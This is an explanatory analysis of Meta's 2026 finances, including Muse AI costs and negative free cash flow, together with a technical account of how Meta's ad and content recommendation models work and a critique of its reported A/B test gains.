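Some of those costs have little to do with running Instagram or selling ads on it. Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops the Muse models, needs highly paid researchers and enormous amounts of computing power. Meta does not say in its releases which segment includes the division's costs, but most of them are almost certainly in Family of Apps, because the costs of the only other segment, Reality Labs, are too small and stable to contain a program that has grown so quickly. In January, Meta also forecast that infrastructure and technical staff, particularly for AI, would drive cost growth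 in 2026, and that this growth would come from Family of Apps.

The 42% margin for Family of Apps understates how profitable the existing apps are, because it includes the cost of developing products that hardly earn anything yet. The margin would have stayed at 49% if the segment's costs had been about $4.5 billion lower. If Meta's spending on frontier AI rose by at least that much from a year before, the fall in the margin doesn't necessarily mean that the apps or the ads became less profitable. An increase of that size is plausible, given that the segment's costs rose by more than $11 billion excluding the charge. Zuckerberg told analysts in July that a substantial amount of Meta's computing power goes toward training models, but Meta has not published the cost, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

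Even Meta would have trouble separating the cost of frontier AI from the cost of its core business. On the October call, Zuckerberg said that Meta had begun testing whether Muse Wonder could improve the recommendation and advertising systems on its own. If it can, part of the cost of Muse Wonder is a cost of selling ads, and it would be inconsistent to credit frontier AI with higher ad revenue while leaving that cost out of the core business.

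Reality Labs is also becoming harder to separate from the rest of Meta. Zuckerberg said personal superintelligence is now central to its work, and Muse was due to arrive on Meta's glasses in November. He expects the segment's loss to narrow from a forecast $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 to about $15 billion in 2027, helped by sales of glasses and slower investment in virtual reality. That reduction of $3 billion to $4 billion equals about ten days of capital expenditure at the third-quarter rate.

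### Free cash flow

Meta's operations generated $32.79 billion of cash in the third quarter of 2026. Capital expenditure was $34.91 billion, so free cash flow was −$2.12 billion, compared with $10.62 billion a year earlier.

| | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $30.00bn | $36.21bn | $32.23bn | $31.86bn | $32.79bn |
| Capital expenditure | $19.37bn | $22.14bn | $19.84bn | $31.08bn | $34.91bn |
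| Free cash flow | $10.62bn | $14.08bn | $12.39bn | $0.78bn | −$2.12bn |

Free cash flow turned negative because capital expenditure, mainly on servers, data centers and network equipment, rose by 80%. Cash from operations rose by 9% over the year. The settlement probably had very little to do with the negative free cash flow, because Meta will make the payments over a decade.

Meta's free cash flow is negative because the company is investing more than it earns, not because its business is failing. But cash from operations has grown much more slowly than revenue, and it has hardly changed since the start of 2026 despite the growth in advertising. Meta's rising costs for cloud services and AI tokens directly reduce cash from operations. Capital expenditure doesn't include rented computing power, so it understates what Meta spends on AI.

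Free cash flow also leaves out some regular payments, such as the $4.28 billion in taxes on shares given to employees and the $1.35 billion in dividends that Meta paid in the second quarter. Similar payments probably explain why its cash and marketable securities fell by about $7.9 billion in the third quarter, from $90.3 billion to $82.4 billion, even though free cash flow was only slightly negative.

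Free cash flow will almost certainly fall in the fourth quarter. Meta expects capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion for the year and had spent about $86 billion by the end of September, which leaves $49 billion to $59 billion for the last three months. Its highest quarterly operating cash flow in the last five quarters was $36.2 billion. Unless operating cash flow exceeds that peak by more than a third, or some of the spending slips into 2027, free cash flow will be far below zero.

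Meta can afford this for a while. At the end of September it had $82.4 billion of cash and securities, nearly as much as its debt of $83.7 billion. But a year earlier it had $44.4 billion of cash and securities and only $28.8 billion of debt. It has since borrowed about $55 billion. It also bought back no shares in the nine months to June 2026, after spending $26 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025. In July it announced a venture with BlackRock, the asset manager, to develop a large data center in El Paso, Texas. Li said such partnerships could supplement the cash from Meta's business.

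### Whether the apps can pay for Muse

Zuckerberg argued on the October call that Meta can afford to let Muse grow before it makes money because the core business produces so much cash. Muse uses a lot of computing power per user, and its basic functions are free. Meta plans to earn commissions from merchants when Muse arranges a purchase, and to sell subscriptions to businesses and heavy users. Zuckerberg expects Muse to use computing power at least ten times as efficiently within a year, and thinks it could be highly profitable within several years.

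Muse's early figures are promising for a product that was six weeks old. About a quarter of the people who had set it up used it on any given day, more than a quarter had used it for shopping, and the average order was over $200. But the sums are still tiny by Meta's standards. If 2.5 million people each placed one $200 order and Meta took a hypothetical 5% commission, it would earn $25 million, compared with capital expenditure of about $380 million a day in the third quarter.

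A tenfold gain in efficiency also might not reduce Meta's total costs. Meta could then serve 100 million people for roughly what it now spends on 10 million, if they used Muse as heavily. Zuckerberg wants billions of users, and Meta is building enough capacity for more than a billion over the next few years. Serving a billion would cost ten times what Meta spends today unless efficiency improved further, and he thinks further improvement is very likely. The plan therefore depends on revenue per user as much as on cheaper computing. He said Meta's apps already earn hundreds of dollars a year from each American user, and predicted that Muse would eventually earn more.

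Investors mainly question when Meta's spending will produce returns. On the July call, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked which of Meta's new businesses would first show a measurable return on the capital invested. Zuckerberg answered that he expected meaningful growth in all of them. Before the October results, Melissa Otto of S&P Global wrote that investors still wanted to know how the spending would produce returns for shareholders, as Gerut reported. Analysts' average forecast for Meta's 2026 capital expenditure had risen by more than $14 billion since April, to about $140 billion.

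Meta has ways to limit the damage if Muse disappoints. Zuckerberg said in July that other companies were offering to pay considerably more for Meta's computing capacity than it had cost. Li said Meta was securing land and power for 2028 and beyond but leaving decisions about chips until later. In October 2025, Zuckerberg had said that in the worst case Meta would slow construction while it grew into its existing capacity. These options would be worth less if the whole industry overbuilt, because the price of computing power would fall just as Meta wanted to sell it. Meta's $454.52 billion of AI commitments also restrict how quickly it could cut back.

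Meta also plans to introduce a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, which it could use to raise money, pay employees or buy companies without weakening Zuckerberg's control. It said it had no specific plan to use them to raise money.

Meta's shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading on the day of the results, but fell the next day. Investors were weighing several things, including higher-than-expected revenue, the launch of Muse, negative free cash flow and the $25 billion New Mexico penalty, so neither movement is good evidence of what they thought about the advertising business.

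## How Meta's AI models select content and ads

Some of the servers that Meta is buying run the models that choose ads and posts for its users. In research papers and on the company's engineering blog, Meta's engineers explain in some detail how these models work and why they need so much computing power. These accounts are less reliable on how well the models perform, because the engineers built the models themselves and Meta decided what to publish.

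When someone approaches an ad slot, Meta has a fraction of a second to choose from tens of millions of ads. It cannot examine every ad closely in that time, so it discards most of them with fast, rough methods and saves the slower, more accurate ones for the rest. Five systems contribute:

| System | What it does | When it does most of its work |
|---|---|---|
| Andromeda | Cuts tens of millions of ads to a few thousand | During the request |
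| GenRecs | Matches ads to people by content, including new ads | During the request |
| Adaptive Ranking Model | Predicts how the person will respond to each remaining ad | During the request |
| Lattice | Lets models for different apps and goals learn from the same data | During training |
| GEM | Trains the smaller models that rank ads | Before the request |

### Finding a few thousand candidates

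Andromeda handles retrieval. Meta previously made the short list with a series of separate models and hand-written rules, which could tailor it to each person only to a limited degree. Meta (2024) explained that Andromeda replaced much of this with one large neural network and arranged the ads in a hierarchy, so the network needs to score only a small fraction of them.

Suppose Meta has 10 million ads in 1,000 groups, and each group contains 100 subgroups of 100 ads. Andromeda could score the 1,000 groups and keep the best 20, then score the 2,000 subgroups in those groups and keep the best 40, and finally score the 4,000 ads in those subgroups. It would compute 7,000 scores instead of 10 million. The real numbers are not public, but Andromeda reduces the number of scores in the same way.

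The shortcut can exclude ads that would have suited the person, because the ranking models never receive ads from groups that score badly. To reduce this risk, Meta trains the hierarchy and the network together, so that the grouping fits the network's predictions. Andromeda also uses more complex models for the more valuable groups of ads, and simpler ones when computing capacity is short.

Meta needed better retrieval partly because its own generative AI tools were increasing the number of ads. By late 2024, more than a million advertisers had used these tools to make over 15 million ads in a single month. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results* that Andromeda can now also consider a wider range of each business's products.

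All these new ads also create what engineers call the cold-start problem. Recommendation systems have traditionally relied on patterns in behavior, such as people who click on one ad also tending to click on another. Nobody has clicked on an ad that started running a minute ago, so there is no pattern to use.

GenRecs avoids this problem by using the content of the ad. If an outdoor shop starts advertising a camping stove, a model that can interpret the ad's words and pictures can match it with someone who watches hiking videos, even before anyone has responded to the ad. Hutchinson quoted Meta as saying that GenRecs works "even with brand-new ads with little engagement history".

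GenRecs is probably short for the Meta Generative Recommender, which Susan Li introduced on the July earnings call. She said it uses large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, to consider an ad's content and a person's preferences together. According to the call transcript (Meta, 2026), it predicts the best ad for the person instead of scoring every possible ad separately. By the time of the call, Meta had put the first such model into its ad retrieval system. Meta has not explained how GenRecs and Andromeda divide the work, or what share of ads GenRecs proposes.

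### Ranking the candidates

The ranking models have far fewer ads to consider, so they can use more computation on each, but they must still respond quickly. The Adaptive Ranking Model, which Meta introduced on Instagram in the fourth quarter of 2025, has a response time of about 100 milliseconds (Meta, 2026), while a chatbot can take several seconds.

Earlier ranking systems used a model of the same complexity for every request. With the Adaptive Ranking Model, Meta sends each request to a model that suits the person's "context and intent". Meta does not say which requests get the most computation. It would make commercial sense to use more where a better choice of ad is worth more, as Andromeda does with valuable groups of ads.

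Much of the saving comes from avoiding repetition. The older models processed each pair of person and ad separately, so they went through the same person's history again for every candidate. The new one processes the history once and uses the result for all of them. If the history takes 100 units of computation and comparing it with an ad takes one unit, the cost for 1,000 ads falls as follows:

| | History processed for every ad | History processed once |
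|---|---|---|
| Original history | 101,000 units | 1,100 units |
| History that costs twice as much to process | 201,000 units | 1,200 units |

The second row shows why the change matters for accuracy as well as cost. A longer history adds so little to the total that Meta can use much more of what a person has done.

The model can have up to about a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its largest tables are close to a terabyte in size, too big for the memory of any one graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large AI models, so Meta splits them across several GPUs. Meta also stores some of the model's numbers less precisely, but only in layers where this hardly affects the predictions. The predictions enter the auction as estimated action rates.

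Meta ranks ads across many apps and for many advertiser goals. For example, one advertiser wants purchases from people scrolling through Facebook, and another wants app installations from people watching Reels. If Meta trained a separate model for each combination of app and goal, every model would have few successes to learn from, because most people who see an ad don't respond to it.

Lattice is Meta's architecture for combining such models. Clicks, for instance, are much more common than purchases, and people who click on a product are presumably more likely to buy it, so a model that learns from both should predict purchases better than one that learns from purchases alone. By the third quarter of 2025, Lattice had consolidated 100 ad models, according to *Meta Platforms Q3 2025* (The Acquirer's Multiple, 2025). Social Media Today describes Lattice more loosely, as overseeing the types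 of ads and how each appears to users.

### What goes into GEM

Meta trains GEM to predict clicks and conversions as accurately as possible. It then uses GEM to improve the hundreds of smaller models that rank the ads people see, rather than to choose ads for live requests directly.

In its first detailed account of GEM, from November 2025, Meta divided GEM's inputs into two groups. Sequence features record what a person has done and in what order, including views, clicks and other interactions with ads and ordinary posts. Non-sequence features describe the person, such as their age and location, and the ad, such as its format, words and images.

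The order of events can change what they mean. Someone who has clicked on six ads for running shoes may be about to buy a pair. If someone else bought a pair through the sixth ad they clicked on, showing them another is probably a waste of money. A simple count of clicks would be the same for both people.

GEM uses an architecture called Wukong to find predictive combinations of non-sequence features. For example, a person's age and an ad's format may each be a weak predictor of whether the person will click, but young people might respond especially well to short videos. Wukong's layers are stacked, so a later layer can combine the combinations from an earlier one.

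Because long histories are harder to use, many systems compress a person's history into a short list of numbers and then compare that summary with the ad. This is fast but can lose details that are relevant to only a few ads, such as an interest in wedding venues eight months ago. GEM's design, InterFormer, keeps the full history available while alternating between layers that process it and layers that combine it with the features of the person and the ad.

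In late 2025, GEM could use a history of thousands of events. The computation required would normally rise steeply with the history's length, because models of this type compare every event with every other. A history of 6,400 events requires about 41 million comparisons (6,400 × 6,400), and one twice as long would require four times as many.

In August 2026, Meta described a method that needs less computation. It divides the history into blocks of 64 events and compares events only within their own block. A history of 6,400 events makes 100 blocks with 4,096 comparisons each, or about 410,000 in total, a hundredth of the original number. These layers no longer compare an event from last week directly with one from last month. But Meta found no loss of quality in the predictions, and other parts of GEM combine information from the whole history.

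Adding a different kind of data can help more than adding more of the same kind. Advertisers care most about purchases, but Meta reported in a post about sequence learning that a mixture of views, clicks and conversions worked better than a history with only one type of action.

### How GEM trains smaller models

In *Meta's Generative Ads Model (GEM)*, Meta engineers Li, Liu and five colleagues (2026) write that running GEM for every ad request would be far too expensive and slow. Meta instead transfers what GEM has learned to smaller models, mainly through knowledge distillation, which trains the smaller models to reproduce GEM's predictions.

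Ordinary training uses only actual outcomes. If 1,000 people see an ad for a tent and one of them buys it, the small model receives one success and 999 failures. A keen camper who nearly bought the tent and someone who would never sleep outdoors both count as failures. GEM's predictions distinguish between them, and might have given the camper a 0.8% chance of buying and the other person a 0.01% chance. A small model that trains on these estimates as well as the outcomes has much more information to learn from.

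Predictions from GEM, the teacher model, can be out of date by the time the student models use them, or fit one app better than another. Meta corrects them with a small component called the Student Adapter, which compares GEM's predictions with the latest results. If GEM has been predicting a 1% response rate for a type of ad and the recent rate is 2%, the adapter can raise the predictions before the students train on them.

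Some of the transfer happens in two steps. GEM trains larger specialist models, which then train the models used for live requests. Meta also copies some of GEM's components directly into smaller models.

The 2026 version added LoopFM, which passes on some of the internal calculations behind GEM's predictions, including GEM's representation of the person's history. Distillation passes on only the predictions. Li and colleagues report that using both doubles the learning transferred, without adding computation or delay. Another new technique, Solaris, does some of the large model's calculations in advance.

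Meta uses a similar approach for long histories. One model processes thousands of a person's past actions in advance and stores the result as a list of numbers. When the person next reaches an ad slot, a faster model combines those numbers with the person's latest actions and the candidate ads. The first model can be large and slow because it doesn't run while the person waits, but it has to summarize the history before the candidate ads are known.

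The small models that rank ads cannot reproduce everything the much larger GEM can do, so they lose some of its accuracy. Meta has said that its transfer methods are twice as effective as standard distillation, but not how much of GEM's advantage the smaller models keep. An improvement in GEM's predictions is therefore weaker evidence about Meta's ads than an improvement in the models that rank them.

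### One model for every app

Li and colleagues write that Meta used to have a separate prediction system for each app, placement and advertising goal, such as app installations or purchases on an advertiser's website. The 2026 version of GEM replaced these systems with one central model that predicts clicks and conversions across Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other ad placements.

The 2025 version could already use people's responses to video ads on Instagram to improve predictions for Facebook's feed, so the change in 2026 was less abrupt than it may seem. That year Meta brought the predictions themselves into one central model. This model acts as a teacher for many smaller models, which still rank the ads in each app.

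With a single teacher model, Meta can concentrate its computing power and engineering effort, and an improvement can spread to all the apps. A new ad placement with little data can benefit from what the model has learned elsewhere. But mistakes can spread just as easily. People also use Facebook and Instagram differently, so a change that improves predictions for one may make them worse for the other.

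### How large GEM is

Meta calls GEM the industry's largest foundation model for recommendation. A foundation model is a large general model from which a company builds more specialized ones. *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the October article does not give GEM's parameter count or the size of its training data, or compare it with a named system from another company. Google, Amazon and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, all run very large recommendation systems, so Meta's claim is not obviously true.

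According to the August post, GEM has trillions of "sparse" parameters and billions of "dense" ones. The sparse parameters are entries in enormous tables, with rows for things such as individual users and ads, and each prediction uses only a few of the rows. The dense parameters take part in every prediction. GEM is therefore less expensive to run than its total parameter count suggests, and comparing that total with the size of a chatbot's model would be misleading.

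Meta trains GEM on several thousand of the latest GPUs, and the computation used for training rose fourfold in 12 months. Over the same period, Meta doubled the share of the chips' theoretical performance that it used, to between 20% and 25%. That explains one doubling of the computation, so the other must have come from more chips, faster chips or longer training. This fits Rijo's report that Meta had doubled the size of GEM's GPU cluster by January 2026.

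The previous expansion depended more on hardware. In November 2025, Meta reported that it had increased training computation 23-fold over its earlier system by using 16 times as many GPUs and improving efficiency 1.43-fold.

A figure of 20% to 25% may look poor, but no large training run gets close to 100%. Meta separates the figure into two parts:

**Overall efficiency = efficiency of one chip × share of it kept when thousands work together**

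If one chip reached 40% of its theoretical performance on its own and kept 60% of that in a large cluster, overall efficiency would be 24%. Meta does not give the actual value of either part.

Advertising data lowers both because one person may have a few hundred recorded actions and another tens of thousands. Padding the shorter histories with blanks to equal length can waste up to half the computation, so Meta wrote its own software to handle histories of different lengths. The chips also have to wait for the one with the most work. In each round, the busiest chip had about 15% more work than average until Meta began pairing batches of long histories with batches of short ones.

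The hardware for training GEM is a small part of Meta's capital expenditure. If Meta uses 5,000 GPUs at $60,000 each, including servers and networking, the cluster cost $300 million. Meta spent more than that on capital projects every day in the third quarter of 2026. The GPU count and price are guesses, but the hardware would still be a small part of capital expenditure if it cost several times as much.

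The total cost of Meta's ad models is certainly much higher, because Meta keeps retraining GEM on new data, runs many experiments and ranks ads for billions of people every day. Ranking ads probably takes far more hardware than training GEM, but Meta does not publish a figure for either. Without one, it is impossible to calculate the return on the AI that selects the ads.

### What Meta means by scaling laws

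Meta keeps enlarging these models because it expects their predictions to improve by an amount it can estimate in advance. Researchers call a predictable relationship between computation and performance a scaling law. Scaling laws first became well known through language models, whose errors fall steadily as developers add computing power, data and parameters.

For ads, Meta measures performance by normalized entropy:

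**Normalized entropy = the model's prediction error ÷ the error from always predicting the average rate**

If 1% of people click on ads, the simplest model predicts a 1% chance of a click for everyone. That model scores 1, and a more accurate one scores lower. A confident prediction that turns out wrong raises the score much more than a cautious one.

In its post on sequence learning, Meta reported a log-linear relationship, which means that each doubling of computation reduces the error by about the same amount. The following numbers are invented:

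| Computation | Total reduction in error | Extra computation for the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | None | None |
| 2 units | 0.2% | 1 unit |
| 4 units | 0.4% | 2 units |
| 8 units | 0.6% | 4 units |

Under a scaling law of this kind, returns diminish because each step brings the same improvement but costs twice as much as the one before. Meta can use the law to estimate the benefit of a larger model before paying for it.

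Recommendation models did not follow such a pattern at first. Li and colleagues attribute this to the variety of data the models use and to constant changes in people's behavior. *Kunlun* (2026) describes a new architecture Meta developed to address the problem. It makes the basic calculations more efficient and moves computation to the parts of the model where it helps most. The paper reports twice the scaling efficiency of the best existing designs, but it compares only model designs, so it doesn't establish whether Meta's ad system is better than Google's. Meta has since used the architecture to make GEM 2.5 times as complex as earlier versions.

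Meta found that a model's depth, width and the length of the histories have to grow together, because whichever lags limits the gains. Adding computation to the model that runs during a request improves predictions faster than adding it to the one that runs beforehand, but the time limit restricts how large the request-time model can be.

Meta says the scaling law for its sequence model "shows no signs of saturation", but that describes only the sizes it has tried, and the trend may not continue beyond them. At Meta's size, very small gains can be worth paying for, since a 0.1% increase in ad revenue would have brought in about $63 million in the third quarter. But the scaling law describes prediction error, and Meta has not published how much revenue it gains from a given reduction in error, so the law cannot show when a larger model would cost more than it earns.

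### Choosing posts and videos

The recommendation systems for posts and videos have the same two stages and are changing in similar ways. Traditional retrieval selects videos for a person based on who has already watched them, which puts new videos at a disadvantage. Facebook has now introduced generative retrieval worldwide for its feed and Reels. Susan Li said on the October call, as translated by Eastmoney, that it labels posts by meaning and selects them as candidates before they have much engagement data.

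Meta has published little about how generative retrieval works on Facebook, but such systems generally borrow from the way LLMs produce text. Just as an LLM predicts the next word in a sentence, generative retrieval uses a person's viewing history to predict the labels of what they might watch next. For someone who has been watching videos about bread, it might produce labels for food, baking and sourdough, then fetch videos with those labels, which can include one posted a minute ago.

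By October, the system covered about a quarter of the posts in Facebook's feed that don't come from a person's friends, and half of the traffic on Reels. Older methods still selected much of what people saw, so the effects on viewing time so far come from a partial rollout.

Since early 2026, Meta has also used an LLM to label every public post in Instagram's feed and Reels by topic, tone and other qualities. Meta can reuse the labels for every viewer, which takes much less computing than running an LLM each time someone opens the app. In the second quarter, Meta began using its Muse models for some of this work, such as summarizing videos and identifying their topics.

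Instagram has also changed its ranking stage, which used to score each Reel by itself but now scores a series of them together. This can matter when a video's appeal depends on what comes before it. For example, a second clip of the same goal is less interesting than the first.

Nearly 45% of the Reels that Instagram recommended in the third quarter were less than a day old, up more than 11 percentage points from the second quarter. The increase suggests that Meta is finding new videos sooner. It does not show that people prefer new videos, since a recommendation system can easily raise this share by favoring recent posts.

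In July, Susan Li said Meta was developing foundation models that would recommend both posts and ads together, as well as recommendation systems built around LLMs from the start. An early version of the LLM-based systems had also followed a scaling law. GEM already learns from people's responses to ordinary posts, but a shared model would make it harder to separate the cost of keeping people in the apps from the cost of showing them ads.

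### Muse and the tools that write ads

For a given person and ad, GEM's main output is a set of probabilities, such as the chance of a click. The "generative" in its name is misleading, because GEM doesn't write ads or hold conversations. Its predictions are easier to check than a chatbot's text, which people judge by its usefulness, because Meta soon finds out whether the person clicked.

Muse Image, one of Meta's tools for creating ads, can make several versions of an ad from an advertiser's material. The retrieval and ranking models then choose who sees each version. The two kinds of AI can reinforce each other, because more versions give the ranking models more to choose from. But an advertiser whose sales rise after adopting both cannot easily tell which one caused the increase.

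Meta selects ads mostly with specialized prediction models, which it would need even if it had no chatbot or personal agent. The success of these models is therefore not evidence that Muse will make money. Meta's work on recommendations and its work on LLMs now overlap, though, because GenRecs and the labeling of posts use LLMs.

Meta is testing whether Muse Wonder can improve these systems by itself, which could increase the overlap. Zuckerberg expects more capable models to make such improvements faster. Muse Wonder would do some of the work of the engineers who design and test the models that choose ads, but would not choose ads itself. People who use the Muse agent can also connect it to Meta's apps to help personalize their posts and ads, which would give the ranking models a new source of data.

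Meta already uses AI agents for some of this engineering. When its engineers develop a better technique for one ranking model, they have to adapt it to many others, and each adaptation requires more training. EconoTimes' *Meta says AI agents cut training costs for some ad models* (2026) reported that with agents' help, engineers could handle three times as many adaptations, and the median training computation fell to a quarter of its previous level. The computation figure covers selected combinations of models and techniques, so the saving across all of Meta's ad models may be smaller.

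## Meta's own tests of its recommendation and ad systems

Meta's accounts record what advertisers paid, but not what they would have paid if the company had kept its old models. Meta can measure a new model's effect with an A/B test, in which some people get the new model and others keep the current one. It has reported gains ranging from 1% more viewing time on Facebook Reels to 18.9% more conversions from ads, often without saying how it measured them.

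### What an A/B test measures

Suppose Meta randomly assigns 10 million Facebook users to a new ad model and another 10 million to the current one. Over two weeks, people in the first group make 103,000 purchases after seeing ads and people in the second make 100,000, a lift of 3%. A holiday or a stronger economy would affect both groups equally, so neither can explain the difference.

Chance can explain a difference between the groups if they make few purchases. With about 100,000 purchases in each group, random variation would usually move the measured lift by less than one percentage point, so a 3% lift is clear evidence of an improvement. With 1,000 purchases in each group, random variation could easily move the lift by eight points in either direction, so a 3% lift would be very weak evidence. Meta has enough users to measure small effects precisely, at least for common actions such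 as clicks.

Tests of ad models have another problem, which is that both groups share the same advertisers' budgets. For example, a shop with a daily budget of $1,000 might normally make 50 sales in each group. If the new model predicts more sales in its group, it bids more there, and the shop's budget shifts toward that group. The shop might then make 55 sales in that group and 45 in the other, a measured lift of 22%, even though it still makes 100 sales in total. Meta can prevent this by dividing each advertiser's budget between the groups, but it has not said whether it did so for the gains it publishes.

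A test's result also depends on what Meta counts. A model could raise the number of purchases that follow ads without helping the advertiser, by showing the ads to people who would have bought the product anyway.

### Viewing time on Reels

The largest content gain Meta reported in the third quarter of 2026 came from making Instagram's Reels more relevant to each viewer. Susan Li said on the October call, in Eastmoney's translation, that these changes raised viewing time on Reels by more than 4%. On Facebook, generative retrieval raised viewing time on Reels by 1%.

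Generative retrieval covered only half of Facebook Reels traffic, and it is unclear whether the 1% rise in viewing time applies to all Reels or only to that half. If it applies to all Reels, the gain in the covered half was about 2%, and extending the system to the rest might add another 1% overall. If it applies only to the covered half, the overall gain so far is about 0.5%.

Extra time on Reels may also replace time elsewhere in the app. For someone who spends 30 minutes a day on Instagram, half of it on Reels, a 4% lift adds 36 seconds of Reels. If 20 of those seconds come from the main feed, total time on Instagram rises by only 16 seconds, or 0.9%. Meta's revenue could rise by less than that, because Reels earns less than the feed.

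Time per person on Instagram grew by at least 10% over the year, so this one set of changes cannot account for most of the increase. Other improvements Meta made during the year may have contributed a good deal, but people may also have spent more time there because creators posted better videos or a rival app became less appealing. An A/B test separates the effect of the tested change from these other causes.

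The same caution applies to Zuckerberg's remark that time per person in Meta AI, the company's chatbot, had doubled since new models began to arrive in April, because the doubling was not measured against people who kept the old system.

### Gains in clicks and conversions

According to Eastmoney's summary of the October call, Meta's executives said AI tools had continued to raise conversions. In two publications from the same month, Meta reported much larger gains than those it had reported in 2025.

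On October 28, Meta announced that improvements to its ad ranking system had produced 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, Hutchinson reported. Two weeks earlier, Li and colleagues wrote that GEM had improved conversions by 18.9% and click-through rates (the share of ad impressions that lead to a click) by 12% across Meta's apps and advertising goals.

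In both cases, conversions rose more than clicks. If the two Facebook gains come from the same test, conversions per click rose about 7% (1.157 ÷ 1.083 ≈ 1.07). That would be good for advertisers, since a model can get more clicks by favoring sensational ads that sell nothing. The calculation is approximate because Meta can also count purchases by people who saw an ad but didn't click it as conversions.

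Meta's earlier gains were smaller and usually applied to one app or one type of ad. Li and colleagues published GEM's first results, for the second quarter of 2025, in their introduction to the model. The figures for the third quarter come from PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*. The table's fourth-quarter figures come from Rijo's history of GEM, reports of Meta's launch of the Adaptive Ranking Model, and PPC Land's *Meta's ad business hits record $58B as AI drives conversion gains*.

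| Quarter | What Meta changed | Where | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | Introduced GEM | Instagram | Conversions +5% |
| Q2 2025 | Introduced GEM | Facebook Feed | Conversions +3% |
| Q3 2025 | Extended Lattice to app ads | Ads for apps | Conversions nearly +3% |
| Q3 2025 | Tried a new ranking model | Instagram | Conversions more than +2% |
| Q3 2025 | Improved Andromeda | Facebook | "Ads quality" +14% |
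| Q4 2025 | Enlarged GEM's training cluster and added sequence learning | Facebook | Ad clicks +3.5% |
| Q4 2025 | Same changes to GEM | Instagram | Conversions more than +1% |
| Q4 2025 | Introduced the Adaptive Ranking Model | Instagram | Conversions +3%, click-through rate +5% |
| Q4 2025 | Merged more models and improved supporting systems | Facebook | "Ads quality" +12% |

Belcourt, a site with machine-written summaries of company results, lists first-quarter 2026 gains of 1.6% in conversions on the main parts of Facebook and Instagram and 6% for ads that send people to an advertiser's web page. These figures are less reliable than the others because the summary may contain errors.

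The jump from gains of 1–5% to a gain of 15.7% could mean that Meta's models began improving much faster in 2026, or that Meta combined the effects of several changes into one figure. Meta attributed the 15.7% gain to "improvements" to the ranking system in general, while it attributed most of the 2025 gains to a particular model.

Meta also publishes revenue run rates (annual totals based on recent sales) for its newer products. The run rate for partnership ads, which businesses run together with online creators, has passed $15 billion. Meta's *2026* (2026), a January post about its business products, reports that the run rate for its video ad generation tools reached $10 billion in late 2025. These numbers measure how widely advertisers use a product. If an advertiser moves $1,000 from an ordinary ad to a partnership ad, the run rate rises by $1,000 but Meta's total revenue doesn't change.

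### Why the gains do not add up

Adding the percentages in the table would overstate how much Meta's ads have improved, partly because many of the gains apply to only some ads. If app ads accounted for 20% of all conversions, for example, Lattice's 3% gain on those ads would raise total conversions by only 0.6%.

Some entries may also describe the same improvement twice. The four conversion gains for Instagram compound to about 11%. The new ranking model that Meta tried on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025 may well be an early version of the Adaptive Ranking Model, which it introduced there the following quarter. If so, the 2% and 3% gains overlap, and leaving out the smaller one reduces the total to about 9%.

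Gains from separate models can also overlap if the models find the same customers. Suppose the old system produces 100,000 purchases, and two new models each produce 3,000 more when Meta tests them separately. If 2,000 of the extra purchases are the same in both tests, using both models adds 4,000 purchases, a 4% gain instead of 6%. Meta can avoid this double counting by testing the second model after installing the first, because the new baseline then includes the first model's gains.

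The measures also differ. Meta's announcements report gains of 14% and 12% in "ads quality" without defining the term. The measure might combine predicted conversions with people's reactions to the ads, but it can't be converted into sales or revenue.

Meta reported an even larger gain from incremental attribution, an optional setting that directs ads toward people who would not otherwise have bought the product. The company said the latest version produced 24% more incremental conversions than its standard attribution model. The standard model aims for total conversions, so it is not surprising that it produces fewer incremental ones. The result may help advertisers choose between the two, but it does not mean that the average Meta ad improved by 24%.

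### What is missing from the GEM figures

Rijo criticized Meta's October account of GEM because it does not state the baseline for the 18.9% and 12% gains, the period over which they built up, or whether they come from A/B tests. Meta could instead have estimated them offline by running the model on past data. Meta also did not say how it averaged the results.

The 18.9% could mean quite different things depending on the baseline. If Meta compared GEM with the system it used before GEM, the figure includes the gains of 3% and 5% from the second quarter of 2025. Those gains were already helping Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, so they cannot explain growth since then. If Meta compared the current GEM with the version from a year earlier, the whole gain is new.

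How the gains are averaged could matter just as much. If nine small advertisers spend $1,000 each and get 20% more conversions, and a large one spends $91,000 and gets 9% more, the average gain per advertiser is 18.9%, but the average weighted by spending is about 10%. The weighted average is much closer to what would affect Meta's revenue.

Li and colleagues also wrote that over the past year GEM had "additionally" raised conversions among "targeted users" by 5.8% on Facebook, 4.1% on Instagram and 1.6% outside Meta's apps, such as on advertisers' websites. Rijo pointed out that Meta did not define "targeted users" or explain whether these smaller gains are part of the 18.9% or come on top of it. If targeted users are only the people whose ads came from the newest models, the gain across all users would be smaller.

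Meta does not appear to have answered these questions publicly. In its October 28 announcement, the company did specify the app and quarter for the gains on Facebook, which makes those figures somewhat easier to interpret than the ones for GEM.

Meta has given more detail about other tests. In October it told brands in Europe, the Middle East and Africa that campaigns with 30% partnership ads had cut the cost of an incremental purchase by 45%, with a confidence level of 92%, as Rijo reported in *Meta says partnership ads cut incremental purchase costs 45% in EMEA tests* (2026). At that level, about one in 12 tests of a change with no effect would appear to show an effect. This is a fairly loose standard, but advertisers can take it into account, and they have no such information for GEM.

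These omissions don't make the GEM figures false. Meta has good reason to measure its models carefully, since it would lose money by installing one that made its ads worse. But it chooses which results to publish, and the largest gains are likely to be partly luck. If Meta tests 100 small improvements and announces the five largest measured lifts, those figures will overstate the true effects on average.

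### The AI business assistant

Meta has also reported results for its AI business assistant, a chatbot that helps companies with their advertising. Meta wrote in January that the assistant would remember a business's goals and suggest ways to improve its ads. According to Meta, businesses that used it got nearly 5% more conversions at the same cost and spent 9% more than similar businesses. Any third-quarter results predate the enhanced version that MediaPost described in October in *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026).

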